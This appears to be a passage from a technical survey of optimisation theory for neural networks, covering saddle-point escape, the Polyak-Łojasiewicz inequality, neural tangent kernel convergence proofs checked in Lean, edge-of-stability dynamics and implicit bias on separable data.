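Adding a little noise solves the problem. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses perturbed gradient descent, which moves to a random point in a small ball whenever the gradient is small and no such move has been made recently. The points from which descent stays stuck form a thin band around the saddle's surface, and a random move is unlikely to land in it. In the example, a move of up to 0.01 typically leaves y at a few thousandths, and escaping from y = 0.005 takes about 56 steps. On the losses of Du and colleagues, the noise undoes the drift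 towards the next saddle, so each escape takes about the same time and the total number of steps is polynomial in d.

Jin and colleagues assume that the loss is L-smooth and that its Hessian changes by at most ρ times the distance moved. With high probability, their method then finds a point where

‖∇f(w)‖ ≤ ε and every curvature is at least −√(ρε)

Perturbed gradient descent takes about L(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps, multiplied by a power of a logarithm that includes the dimension, to find an approximate second-order stationary point. At such a point, the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε). Plain gradient descent needs about as many steps, without the logarithmic factor, just to find a small gradient. An approximate second-order stationary point need not be close to a minimum. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a saddle whose most negative curvature is −0.01 qualifies. To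 conclude that a minimum is near, a proof must also assume that every saddle has a direction of more negative curvature than this.

SGD has noise of its own. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) proves that with step sizes proportional to 1/k^p, where 0 < p ≤ 1, SGD has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle or to a smooth connected set of strict saddles whose nonzero curvatures are bounded away from zero. This holds from any starting point, even one on the surface that leads into the saddle.

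The theorem makes a strong assumption about the noise, which must be bounded and have at least some fixed average size in every direction at every point. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that a typical loss meets this condition if it is a sum of at least as many terms as there are parameters. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, in which case the noise lies in the span of the examples' gradients and is zero in some directions. Lee and colleagues had already warned that sampling noise often does not meet such conditions. The theorem also requires a smooth loss whose value grows in every direction away from its low points, and a ReLU network's loss has neither property.

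### Saddles with no negative curvature

The function x³ has a stationary point at 0 that is neither a minimum nor a maximum, and its curvature there is zero. With η = 0.1, gradient descent takes x to x(1 − 0.3x). From any start between 0 and 10/3, x stays positive, shrinks at every step and converges to 0. A random start can therefore end at this saddle with positive probability, so the theorems above need the strictness assumption. Checking the curvature at each iterate would not reveal the problem, because the curvature is 6x, which is positive whenever x is.

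Deep networks have such degenerate saddles. The simplest case is a linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. With one weight per layer, three layers, input 1 and correct output 1, the loss is

½(xyz − 1)² = ½ − xyz + ½x²y²z²

The gradient and Hessian are both zero at the origin, but the origin is a saddle because the leading term, −xyz, takes both signs nearby. With two layers, the leading term would be −xy and the saddle would be strict.

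Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, proved that almost every start avoids the three-layer saddle if the weights move continuously along −∇f. The exceptions include starts with x = y = z < 0, which lead into the saddle. The proof treats the distance from the saddle and the direction from it separately. Close to the saddle, the lowest-order term of the loss, here −xyz, controls the motion, and the direction moves along the unit sphere so that this term decreases. To reach the saddle, the direction has to settle at a stationary point on the sphere where the term is zero or positive. The theorem requires every such point to have a direction of negative curvature along the sphere, so that almost every run moves away from it. The argument fails for x³, where every positive start converges to 0, because the sphere consists only of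 the points 1 and −1 and the direction cannot change.

The theorem also requires the stationary points on the sphere to be isolated. The saddle at zero weights in a deep linear network meets the curvature requirement whenever the data have some linear relation between inputs and outputs, but it may not meet the isolation requirement. Achour and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that isolation is unnecessary. Their theorem concerns continuous motion instead of gradient steps, and they apply it to networks without activation functions. It leaves the question open for the degenerate saddles of ordinary nonlinear networks.

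### Limits on any algorithm

Degenerate points are difficult for every method. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that deciding whether a point is a local minimum is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on all inputs unless P = NP. *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) shows that, for polynomials, the test takes polynomial time up to degree three and is NP-hard from degree four.

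The hard cases look like this. Take a symmetric table of numbers Q_ij and the polynomial

p(x) = Σ Q_ij x_i² x_j²

The function f(x) = Σ Q_ij x_i² x_j² has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin. Since the squares x_i² can be any non-negative numbers z_i, the origin is a local minimum exactly when Σ Q_ij z_i z_j ≥ 0 for every non-negative z. Testing that condition is NP-hard. But confirming a local minimum is quick when the gradient is zero and the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues.

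Finding a local minimum is a separate problem from testing whether a given point is one, because a function with a point that is hard to test may also have a minimum that is easy to find and verify. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (2020) proves that deciding whether a degree-four polynomial has any local minimum is also NP-hard.

To study approximate solutions, complexity theorists use classes of search problems that always have an answer. PLS contains the problems that can be solved by repeatedly moving to a better neighbour, and PPAD contains those that can be solved by following a path through a huge graph to its end. In both cases the number of moves may be exponential. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proved that the class CLS, for continuous local search, is exactly the overlap of the two. It also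 proved that finding an approximate stationary point on the unit square is CLS-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in CLS. A point on the edge of the square also counts as stationary if any further improvement would require leaving the square.

| Task, for smooth functions | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Approximate stationary point on the unit square | CLS-complete |
| Approximate stationary point on the whole plane | PLS-complete |
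| Approximate second-order stationary point on either | PLS-complete |

The other two rows come from *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026), which surveys earlier results and adds new proofs. The paper uses the last row to show that, unless PLS and CLS are the same, no deterministic method with a continuous, efficiently computable update can guarantee that it stops only near second-order stationary points. The function (x² − 1)², with minima at −1 and 1 and a maximum at 0, illustrates the obstacle. A descent rule has to move left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it, so a continuous rule has to stay still at 0. The limit does not apply to perturbed gradient descent, because its updates are partly random.

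These results are consistent with the step counts for gradient descent, because the hardness appears only when the required precision is exponentially small. Gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, which is acceptable for ε = 0.01 but comes to about 10¹⁸ for thirty binary digits of accuracy.

Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, found that computing an approximate stationary point is hard even at coarse precision. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every cubic polynomial that has a stationary point, even if the allowed gradient length grows almost like the square root of the number of variables. This holds even when some stationary point has all its coordinates in {−1, 0, 1}. The descent bound does not apply to cubic polynomials because they have no lower bound and no finite L. Assuming L-smoothness in a convergence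 theorem therefore removes much of the problem's difficulty.

None of these results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a Lean-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis no longer have that support, but NP-hardness needs only P ≠ NP, which remains open.

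### Certifying one finished run

A user who has trained a network may not care whether the training method reaches a local minimum from almost every starting point. For that user, a proof that this run ended near a local minimum is enough. Like the perceptron certifier, the proof need not depend on how the run got there.

Let w̄ be the final parameters, and suppose that the gradient there is no longer than ε and that every curvature is at least μ > 0 throughout a ball of radius r around w̄. At a distance r from w̄, the loss is then at least

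f(w̄) − εr + μr²/2

If r > 2ε/μ, this is more than f(w̄). The point in the ball with the lowest loss is therefore in the interior, so it is a local minimum. It is also within ε/μ of w̄, because the gradient grows at a rate of at least μ from the minimum to w̄.

The curvature condition concerns infinitely many points, so testing a sample of them can't prove it. Interval arithmetic can cover them all because it computes with ranges of numbers. It rounds the lower end of each result down and the upper end up, so the true value always lies inside. Suppose the run on the example ended at (0.001, 0.999), where the gradient is shorter than 0.0023, and let r = 0.09. Every point in the ball has y in [0.9, 1.1], so y² lies in [0.81, 1.21] and the curvature 3y² − 1 lies in [1.43, 2.63]. The other curvature is 1, so μ = 1 works, and a minimum lies within 0.0023 of the final point. The true distance to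 the minimum at (0, 1) is about 0.0014.

Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir used a similar computer-assisted proof in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018). They studied networks that add up the outputs of several ReLU units, with normally distributed inputs and correct answers from another network of the same form. For networks with 6 to 20 units, they proved that the loss has local minima above zero, although zero is attainable. Averaging the loss over the inputs smooths out its kinks, so the proof can use its curvature.

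The method does not extend easily to ordinary networks. In a standard ReLU network, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output, so minima lie on curves along which the curvature is zero, and no μ > 0 exists. Safran and Shamir's networks have no adjustable output weights, so they lack this symmetry. Size is also a problem, because the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has 10¹² entries.

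### What has been machine-checked

The strict-saddle theorem appears to have only paper proofs. Tracing runs back to their starting points should be manageable in Lean, because Mathlib has the inverse function theorem and a proof that differentiable maps send measure-zero sets to measure-zero sets. But the proof also needs the centre-stable manifold theorem, which seems to have no machine-checked proof. The same seems true of the guarantees for perturbed gradient descent and for SGD near saddles, and of the theorem about degenerate saddles.

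Formal work on related questions is recent. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, formalised Lyapunov's stability theory, which proves that a system stays near a resting point by finding a quantity that never increases. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) develops a general version in Rocq, along with theorems on the existence and uniqueness of solutions to differential equations. Stability theory can show that runs starting near a strict minimum stay near it, but proving saddle avoidance requires a result about how few runs stay near an unstable point.

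A certificate for a single run needs far less mathematics, and its proof takes a few lines. Guillaume Melquiond's Interval library already lets Rocq prove bounds on formulas by interval arithmetic, so a complete machine-checked certificate would be easy to produce for a loss as small as the example. Safran and Shamir ran their computation outside any proof assistant, so their result still depends on the correctness of ordinary numerical software.

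## Proving that wide networks reach zero training error

A network at a local minimum can still get many training examples wrong. To rule this out, a proof needs an assumption that ties the gradient to the loss, so that training cannot stall while the loss is high. Very wide networks satisfy such an assumption near their starting point, and one such proof, for two-layer networks, has now been fully checked in Lean.

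### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality

Let f* be the lowest value of the loss f. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires that for some μ > 0 and every w,

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μ(f(w) − f*)

Where the gradient is zero, this implies f(w) = f*. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, so there are no saddle points or poor local minima to rule out.

Boris Polyak published the condition in 1963, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, brought it into wide use with a very short proof. With step size 1/L, the descent lemma guarantees a decrease of at least ‖∇f(w_k)‖²/(2L). By the PL inequality, this is at least (μ/L)(f(w_k) − f*), so each step removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap:

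f(w_k) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)^k (f(w₀) − f*)

The loss need not be convex. For example, x² + 3sin²x satisfies the inequality with μ = 1/32, although it is concave for x between about 0.96 and 2.19.

Bryant and colleagues verified this result in Isabelle for a program that stops when the gradient is no longer than ε. They proved that it stops after at most

ln(2L(f₀ − f*)/ε²) / ln(1/(1 − μ/L))

steps, rounded up. With L = 10, f₀ − f* = 5 and μ = 0.1, getting the gradient down to 0.01 takes at most 1375 steps. Smoothness alone guarantees this only after a million.

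The 2016 paper also included a theorem about SGD, which assumed that the sampled gradients are bounded. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt acknowledge in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026) that this assumption conflicts with the PL inequality. One fix is to bound only the noise.

Their retrospective also lists the most important objection here, which is that no standard network satisfies the inequality everywhere, because its loss has stationary points that are not global minima. Even where the inequality holds, μ can be so small that the guaranteed convergence is too slow to be useful.

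### Why wide networks satisfy it near the start

The inequality only has to hold where training goes. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, showed that for squared error it comes down to one matrix. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples (output minus correct answer), so that the loss is ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th output with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, and therefore

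‖∇f‖² = rᵀJJᵀr ≥ λ_min(JJᵀ)·‖r‖² = 2λ_min(JJᵀ)·f

This is the PL inequality with f* = 0 and μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue of K = JJᵀ. The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. Each entry is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two training inputs. If the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive, a small change in the parameters can reduce any combination of errors. If the network has fewer parameters than training examples, K always has a zero eigenvalue, so this condition fails.

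For the loss ½(uv − 1)², with a single training example, K is the number u² + v². It is zero only at the origin, which is a saddle point. The global minima form the curve uv = 1, and the loss is not convex near any of them, because a straight line between two nearby minima leaves the curve. Liu and colleagues argue that this lack of local convexity is typical of networks with more parameters than examples, so a theory based on convexity fails even near a minimum, while one based on K can work.

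The smallest eigenvalue of K depends on the data. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for K in an infinitely wide ReLU network that trains only its hidden weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle φ, the diagonal entries are ½ and the off-diagonal entries are cos φ·(π − φ)/(2π). The smallest eigenvalue is ½ when the inputs are at a right angle, but only 0.035 when they are 10 degrees apart. It is small for nearly identical inputs, which are hard to fit when their labels differ.

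Width helps because it keeps K almost constant. Suppose the network sums the outputs of p hidden neurons and divides by √p. The gradient of the network's output with respect to each neuron's weights then has size about 1/√p. If each neuron's weights move by about 1/√p in a helpful direction, the output changes by about p·(1/√p)·(1/√p) = 1, which is enough to correct the errors. So the wider the network, the less each neuron's weights have to move, and the less K changes.

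Liu and colleagues turned this into a theorem for networks of any depth with smooth activations. If the PL inequality holds with constant μ in a large enough ball around the initial weights, the ball contains a point with zero loss, and gradient descent converges to such a point at a geometric rate. The required radius is proportional to 1/μ. They proved that a sufficiently wide network meets this condition, but the width their proof requires grows like a high power of the radius, the 20th for three hidden layers.

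They also proved a version for SGD with a constant step size. In this version, the loss does not level off above zero as it does in the examples with fixed noise. Every training example has zero gradient when the loss is zero, so the sampling noise disappears as the loss approaches zero.

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) proves an earlier theorem for two-layer ReLU networks. In these networks, K depends on which neurons are active for which inputs, and the proof shows that most of these patterns never change during training. The 2019 paper restates the sufficient width as proportional to n⁶/λ₀⁴, with further factors for the size of the starting weights and the allowed failure probability. Here λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width K. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, n⁶ alone is about 5 × 10²⁸.

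### The Lean proof for two-layer networks

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, machine-checked an argument of this type from start to finish. The network has p hidden neurons and computes

N(x) = (1/√p)·Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x + b_j)

Training changes the output weights a_j and input weights w_j but not the biases b_j. The activation σ can be tanh. To initialize the network, one draws p/2 neurons at random, duplicates each, and gives the two neurons in each pair output weights +1 and −1. The pairs cancel, so the network initially outputs 0 for every input and the error list is r(0) = −y, where y lists the correct answers. Training makes the two neurons in a pair differ, because their opposite signs push their input weights in opposite directions.

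The parameters θ move continuously along the negative gradient, so their velocity is −Jᵀr. The errors change at the rate J times this velocity, which gives the residual equation

ṙ = −K(θ)r

So ‖r‖² changes at the rate −2rᵀKr. If the smallest eigenvalue of K stays above λ₀/4, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2). The rest of the proof shows that the eigenvalue does stay above λ₀/4.

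At the start, K is an average of p/2 independent random matrices, one for each pair of neurons. The theorem assumes that its expected value has smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0. The matrix Bernstein inequality then limits how far the average strays. Let X_i be independent random symmetric n × n matrices with mean zero and size at most R, where the size of a matrix is its largest absolute eigenvalue. In the form that Zhu uses,

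P(‖ΣX_i‖ ≥ s) ≤ 4n·exp(−s²/(2v + 2Rs/3))

where v is an upper bound on the variance of the sum. The usual proof for numbers relies on e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b, which generally fails for matrices. A theorem that Elliott Lieb proved in 1973 fills the gap, and Zhu had to prove it in Lean first. Zhu splits K into one part from the output weights and one from the input weights, and applies the inequality to each with s = λ₀/4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest eigenvalue at the start is therefore at least λ₀/2.

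During training, the smallest eigenvalue of K must not fall by more than another λ₀/4. The argument for this looks circular. K stays close to its starting value if the neurons move little, and they move little if the errors decay fast, because their speed is proportional to the errors. But the errors decay fast only if K stays close to its starting value.

A first-exit argument avoids this circularity. Let D be a distance such that K changes by less than λ₀/4 while every neuron is within D of its start. Suppose some neuron reaches distance D, and consider the first moment when this happens. Until then K had changed by less than λ₀/4, so the errors decayed exponentially, and integrating the neuron's speed over time shows that it moved at most some distance B. B is proportional to 1/√p, so in a wide enough network B is less than D. This contradicts the assumption that the neuron reached D,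 so every neuron stays within D of its start.

The final theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the continuous path exists, is unique, and satisfies

‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖²·e^(−λ₀t/2)

for all times t ≥ 0. With 16 labels of ±1 and λ₀ = 0.059, the right side falls below 1 by time 94. From then on every single error is smaller than 1, so every output has the correct sign. For these networks the theorem therefore promises what the perceptron theorem does, a model with no mistakes on its training data, and it does not require the data to be linearly separable.

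| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Expected K has smallest eigenvalue at least λ₀ > 0 | assumed |
| σ and its derivative are bounded, and the derivative does not change too abruptly | assumed in general, proved for tanh |
| Fixed biases, paired start, squared error, bounded inputs | assumed |
| Width above explicit thresholds | assumed |
| Smallest eigenvalue of K at the start is at least λ₀/2, with probability at least 1 − δ | proved |
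| Residual equation | proved |
| Neurons move little and K stays close to its start | proved |
| Path exists and is unique | proved |

The assumption on λ₀ has been proved on paper for common cases, such as tanh with normally distributed initial weights, zero biases and no two inputs on the same line through the origin. It can fail for other initial weights and biases. If all input weights and biases started at zero, K would contain only the inner products of the inputs, and it would have a zero eigenvalue whenever there were more examples than input coordinates. The theorem excludes ReLU, whose outputs are unbounded and whose slope jumps.

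### How wide the network has to be

For tanh, inputs of length at most 1 and labels with ‖y‖ = √n, the constants in the Lean statement give B = 12n/(λ₀√p) and D = λ₀/(56n). The condition B < D then becomes

p > (672·n²/λ₀²)²

Zhu drew ten sets of 16 random inputs in 8 dimensions and numerically estimated λ₀ for each, getting values between 0.048 and 0.066. The median estimate requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, and the smallest estimate requires about 5.4 × 10¹⁵. Each neuron has 9 trained parameters (8 input weights and one output weight), so the network would have between 2.3 × 10¹⁶ and 4.9 × 10¹⁶ parameters. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take 90 to 190 petabytes.

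Nearly all of this width is needed to keep the neurons from moving far during training. The Bernstein step needs only about 2 × 10⁸ neurons, while D is less than 0.0001 in these examples. The bound also grows like n⁴ even if λ₀ does not shrink, so doubling the number of training points multiplies the width it requires by 16. Zhu concedes that the theorem certifies the classical theory and has little direct practical use.

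### What the formalisation exposed

Writing the proof in Lean made several choices explicit, including the value of v in the Bernstein inequality. A standard choice is R² times the number of matrices, which assumes that every pair of neurons always disturbs K by the largest possible amount. Zhu's Lean version takes v as an argument, which made it easy to compare this crude value with the actual variance. For 16 points in 8 dimensions, keeping K within 0.3 of its mean with 99% probability takes about 400,000 neurons with the crude value and typically about 8,900 with the actual variance. The crude value required 36 to 53 times as many neurons in this setting, and 94 to 121 times as many for 32 points in 16 dimensions. These ratios are numerical estimates, but the sharper inequality, which was already known, is proved in Lean. The main theorem still uses the crude value, and changing it would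 not lower the total width because the other condition determines that width.

A common argument about wide networks depends on how one measures the distance between two settings of the parameters. It bounds the gap between the network and its linear approximation by half the size of the second derivative times the squared distance moved. In Euclidean length, the second derivative shrinks like 1/√p and the distance stays bounded, so the gap vanishes in wide networks. Zhu's main theorem instead measures distance by the largest change in any neuron. By that measure, all p neurons can move by 1 at once and the second derivative grows like √p, so a bounded distance is no longer enough to show that the gap vanishes. An older lemma in the project had assumed a second-derivative bound that cannot hold. The obstacle seems less serious than it sounds, because the main theorem shows that no neuron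 moves by more than a multiple of 1/√p, and √p·(1/√p)² is again 1/√p. Zhu instead proved the Euclidean version, under assumptions that have yet to be connected to the main theorem.

The version that Zhu submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement in the circular argument. The final version proves the bound, but Lean accepted both versions. Some of the code printed in the submitted paper also differed from the real code, so a script now extracts the printed code from the source. Zhu produced the project's roughly 76,600 lines with AI assistance, and the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

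### The objection that nothing is learned

If no neuron moves by more than 0.0001, the hidden layer responds to its inputs at the end of training almost exactly as it did at random initialisation, so the network fits the data by recombining random features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named this lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and attributed it to the scaling of the model rather than to width itself. When a model's output is multiplied by a large factor, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, and the model behaves like its linear approximation. In experiments, they found that convolutional networks for images performed worse in this regime, and therefore considered it unlikely to explain the success of deep learning.

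According to *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), pretraining has no effect in the infinite-width limit, because fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a random one. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called the lack of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of real networks. When they trained word representations and tested them on analogies, the NTK's accuracy was close to zero. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes part of this, arguing that vanishingly small changes in infinitely many neurons can add up, and proposes a way to recover features that change during training. That would not alter the convergence theorem, but it would weaken the case that the theorem describes networks that learn no features.

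*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that a very wide network need not be lazy. Mean-field theory divides the sum of the p neurons by p instead of √p, so the distance each neuron has to move does not depend on p, and the theory tracks the distribution of all neurons. Yang and Hu's scaling extends feature learning to deep networks, but convergence theory is weaker for these scalings. An and Lu note that mean-field convergence results exist for shallow networks but are incomplete for deep ones, and *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) describes mean-field results that assume infinite width and infinitely small steps.

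The same paper studies networks without activation functions, which do not need to be very wide to converge. The loss ½(uv − 1)² shows one reason. If u and v move continuously along the negative gradient, u² − v² never changes. If they start at (2, 0), it stays at 4, so K = u² + v² is always at least 4 and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−8t). The parameters end near (2.06, 0.49), so K stays large even though v moves by about half a unit. But linear networks can only represent linear functions, and gradient descent in discrete steps does not conserve u² − v² exactly.

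For nonlinear networks of finite width, *From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) gives a condition on the network's actual K under which the PL inequality holds in a region. The user still has to show that K meets the condition and that training stays in the region. Liu and colleagues also considered networks that cannot fit all their data, which may include very large models trained on even larger data sets. They require the inequality only while the loss exceeds some ε, and prove that gradient descent then brings the loss below ε at a geometric rate. They conjecture that many large models behave this way throughout training.

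## Where real training breaks the assumptions

In a network of ordinary width, the curvature of the loss usually grows during training, often until the step is too long for the descent inequality to guarantee progress. The curvature barely changes in a very wide network, so a step size that is safe at the start stays safe. Many convergence theorems also assume that the loss has a minimum for the parameters to approach and that each update is a gradient step. Both assumptions often fail when people train classifiers and language models.

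### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, a gradient step multiplies the deviation from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the deviation grows if λ exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent therefore converges only if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. For example, the loss 10u² + v²/2 has curvature 20 along u and 1 along v. With η = 0.09, both parameters shrink toward zero, although u changes sign at every step. With η = 0.11, each step multiplies u by −1.2, and its magnitude grows about 9000-fold in 50 steps.

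Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of many networks during training with exact gradients. It tended to rise to 2/η and then hover at or slightly above that value. One experiment used a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, 5000 images from CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs) and η = 0.01. When the sharpness passed 2/η = 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss kept falling, though unevenly.

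The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text. It also appeared with momentum, which combines each gradient with earlier ones. For classical momentum with parameter β, the limit is (2 + 2β)/η.

Smaller steps avoid the problem but take far too long. When a standard convolutional network called VGG was trained on CIFAR-10 along a nearly continuous path, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2227.6. A constant step size that keeps the sharpness within the limit throughout training must be below 2/2227.6, or about 0.0009, and would need at least 16,622 steps. Training with η = 0.16 took 329 steps.

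A convergence proof based on smoothness requires a step size η below 2/L, where L bounds the curvature at least along the path of training. At the edge of stability, the curvature on the path is slightly more than 2/η, so any such L is too large to satisfy the condition. Lyu's machine-checked lemma requires even shorter steps, of at most 1/L. Setting η to 1 divided by the current sharpness at every step would restore the guarantee. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues tried this, the loss fell at every step, but the network trained much more slowly than with a constant step size that often raised the loss.

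With random samples, the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, so the evidence against SGD convergence proofs that assume smoothness is less direct. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that an SGD step sometimes raises the loss even on average over the possible samples, although a smaller step from the same point would have lowered it.

### Central flows

A small example shows how training can cross the limit without diverging. Take the loss

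f(x, y) = yx²/2 − 0.01y

For positive y this is a valley along the y-axis. Its floor slopes gently down towards larger y, and the curvature across it is y, so the valley narrows on the way down. With η = 0.1 the limit on the curvature is 20, and a gradient step is

x ← (1 − 0.1y)x and y ← y + 0.001 − 0.05x²

While x is tiny, y climbs by 0.001 per step. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 0.02, y starts to fall, and after it drops below 20, x shrinks again. The two balance at y = 20, with x alternating between 0.141 and −0.141. There the gradient has length 2.8 at every step, so it never tends to zero.

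*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains the general case with the third-order term of the Taylor series. If the parameters swing a distance x to either side of a point along the sharpest direction, the average gradient over the swings contains an extra term, x²/2 times the gradient of the sharpness. The swings therefore push training towards flatter regions.

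Their central flow is a differential equation for the path with the swings averaged out. While the sharpness S is below 2/η, the flow is ordinary gradient flow, which means continuous motion along −∇f. When one curvature has reached the limit and gradient flow would raise it further, the equation becomes

dw/dt = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S), where σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇f⟩/‖∇S‖²

This σ² is the only value that keeps S at 2/η, and it is the predicted average squared size of the swings. On the valley floor of the example, ∇S is (0, 1) and −∇f is (0, 0.01), so σ² is 0.02, which matches the swings of 0.141. The flow removes the part of the motion that would increase the sharpness and keeps the rest. In the example, this removes all the motion and progress stops, but a network has many other directions in which its loss can fall.

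Cohen, Damian and colleagues proved that the loss never rises along the central flow, and that it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point. They did not prove that gradient descent stays close to the central flow, but supported this with an informal derivation and with experiments using exact gradients, in which the flow predicted the smoothed loss curves of several kinds of network. The predictions were worse for very large step sizes and for some runs with cross-entropy. Damian and other colleagues had proved in 2023, under certain conditions, that gradient descent itself follows a similar constrained path when only one curvature is at the limit.

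*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) describes a setting in which the central flow should become exact. The loss is g + εh, where g is a valley with a level floor and εh tilts the floor slightly, as −0.01y does in the example. The parameters cross the valley at every step, the swings grow and shrink over about 1/√ε steps, and movement along the floor takes about 1/ε steps. Separating these timescales gives the central flow as ε approaches zero.

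Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method does not bound the terms it drops. The method also requires the assumption that the limiting path's sharpness stays at or below 2/η. This assumption fails in the example if x starts at exactly 0, because x then stays at 0 while y climbs past 20 and keeps climbing.

The central flow also holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, while real training overshoots when it first gets there. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the overshoot by giving the size of the swings an equation of its own. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to momentum and to Adam, the optimiser discussed below. They start from a function of two successive parameter settings:

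f(w) + f(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Its gradient is zero in exactly two cases. Either w and w′ are the same stationary point of the loss, or gradient descent alternates between them, as it does between the two walls of the valley. A convergence theorem for this regime would probably have to show convergence to such pairs, since the gradient of the loss need not approach zero.

### Losses without a minimum

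Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy. For two classes, this loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label (+1 or −1) times the model's output. The loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. If a linear model w·x classifies every training example correctly, doubling w doubles every m and lowers the loss, so no finite w is a minimum. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient to zero, but the parameters go to infinity, so they never settle at a local minimum.

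The direction w/‖w‖ can still converge, and it alone determines the answers of a linear model. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that for almost all linearly separable data sets

w_t = ŵ·log t + a bounded remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector with y(ŵ·x) ≥ 1 for every example. It points in the direction with the largest margin, which is also the direction that gives the smallest mistake bound for the perceptron. The reason is that an example pulls on w with a strength of about e^(−m) once m is large. If w has length 10, an example with m = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with m = 20, so the examples closest to the boundary determine the direction.

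The loss shrinks like 1/t, but the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a million steps to a trillion divides the loss by about a million but only halves the error in the direction. Soudry and colleagues suggest this as a reason further training can still improve a classifier that already makes no mistakes on its training data.

For deep networks, the corresponding theorems mostly require the output to scale with the parameters. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by 8. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that gradient flow on such a network converges in direction. They showed that the path of w/‖w‖ on the unit sphere has finite length, much as the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz proofs do for other paths. This required a new version of the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz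 inequality that holds as the parameters go to infinity and allows both kinks and exponentials. Tameness is again essential, because a version of the Mexican hat with the same scaling makes the direction spiral forever.

The theorem applies only once the sum of the losses on all examples is below log 2, so the network must already classify every example correctly. It excludes networks with biases or skip connections (links that bypass a layer), but the margins also converged in an experiment on a network with both. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks that scale in nearly this way.

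*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. In a linear model these conditions guarantee the largest margin, but in a deep network the limiting direction can satisfy them without having the largest possible margin.

Parameters can also diverge under squared error. Suppose a network with two softplus units has to learn the function x². Writing s for softplus, it can compute

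(4/ε²)·[s(εx) + s(−εx) − 2s(0)]

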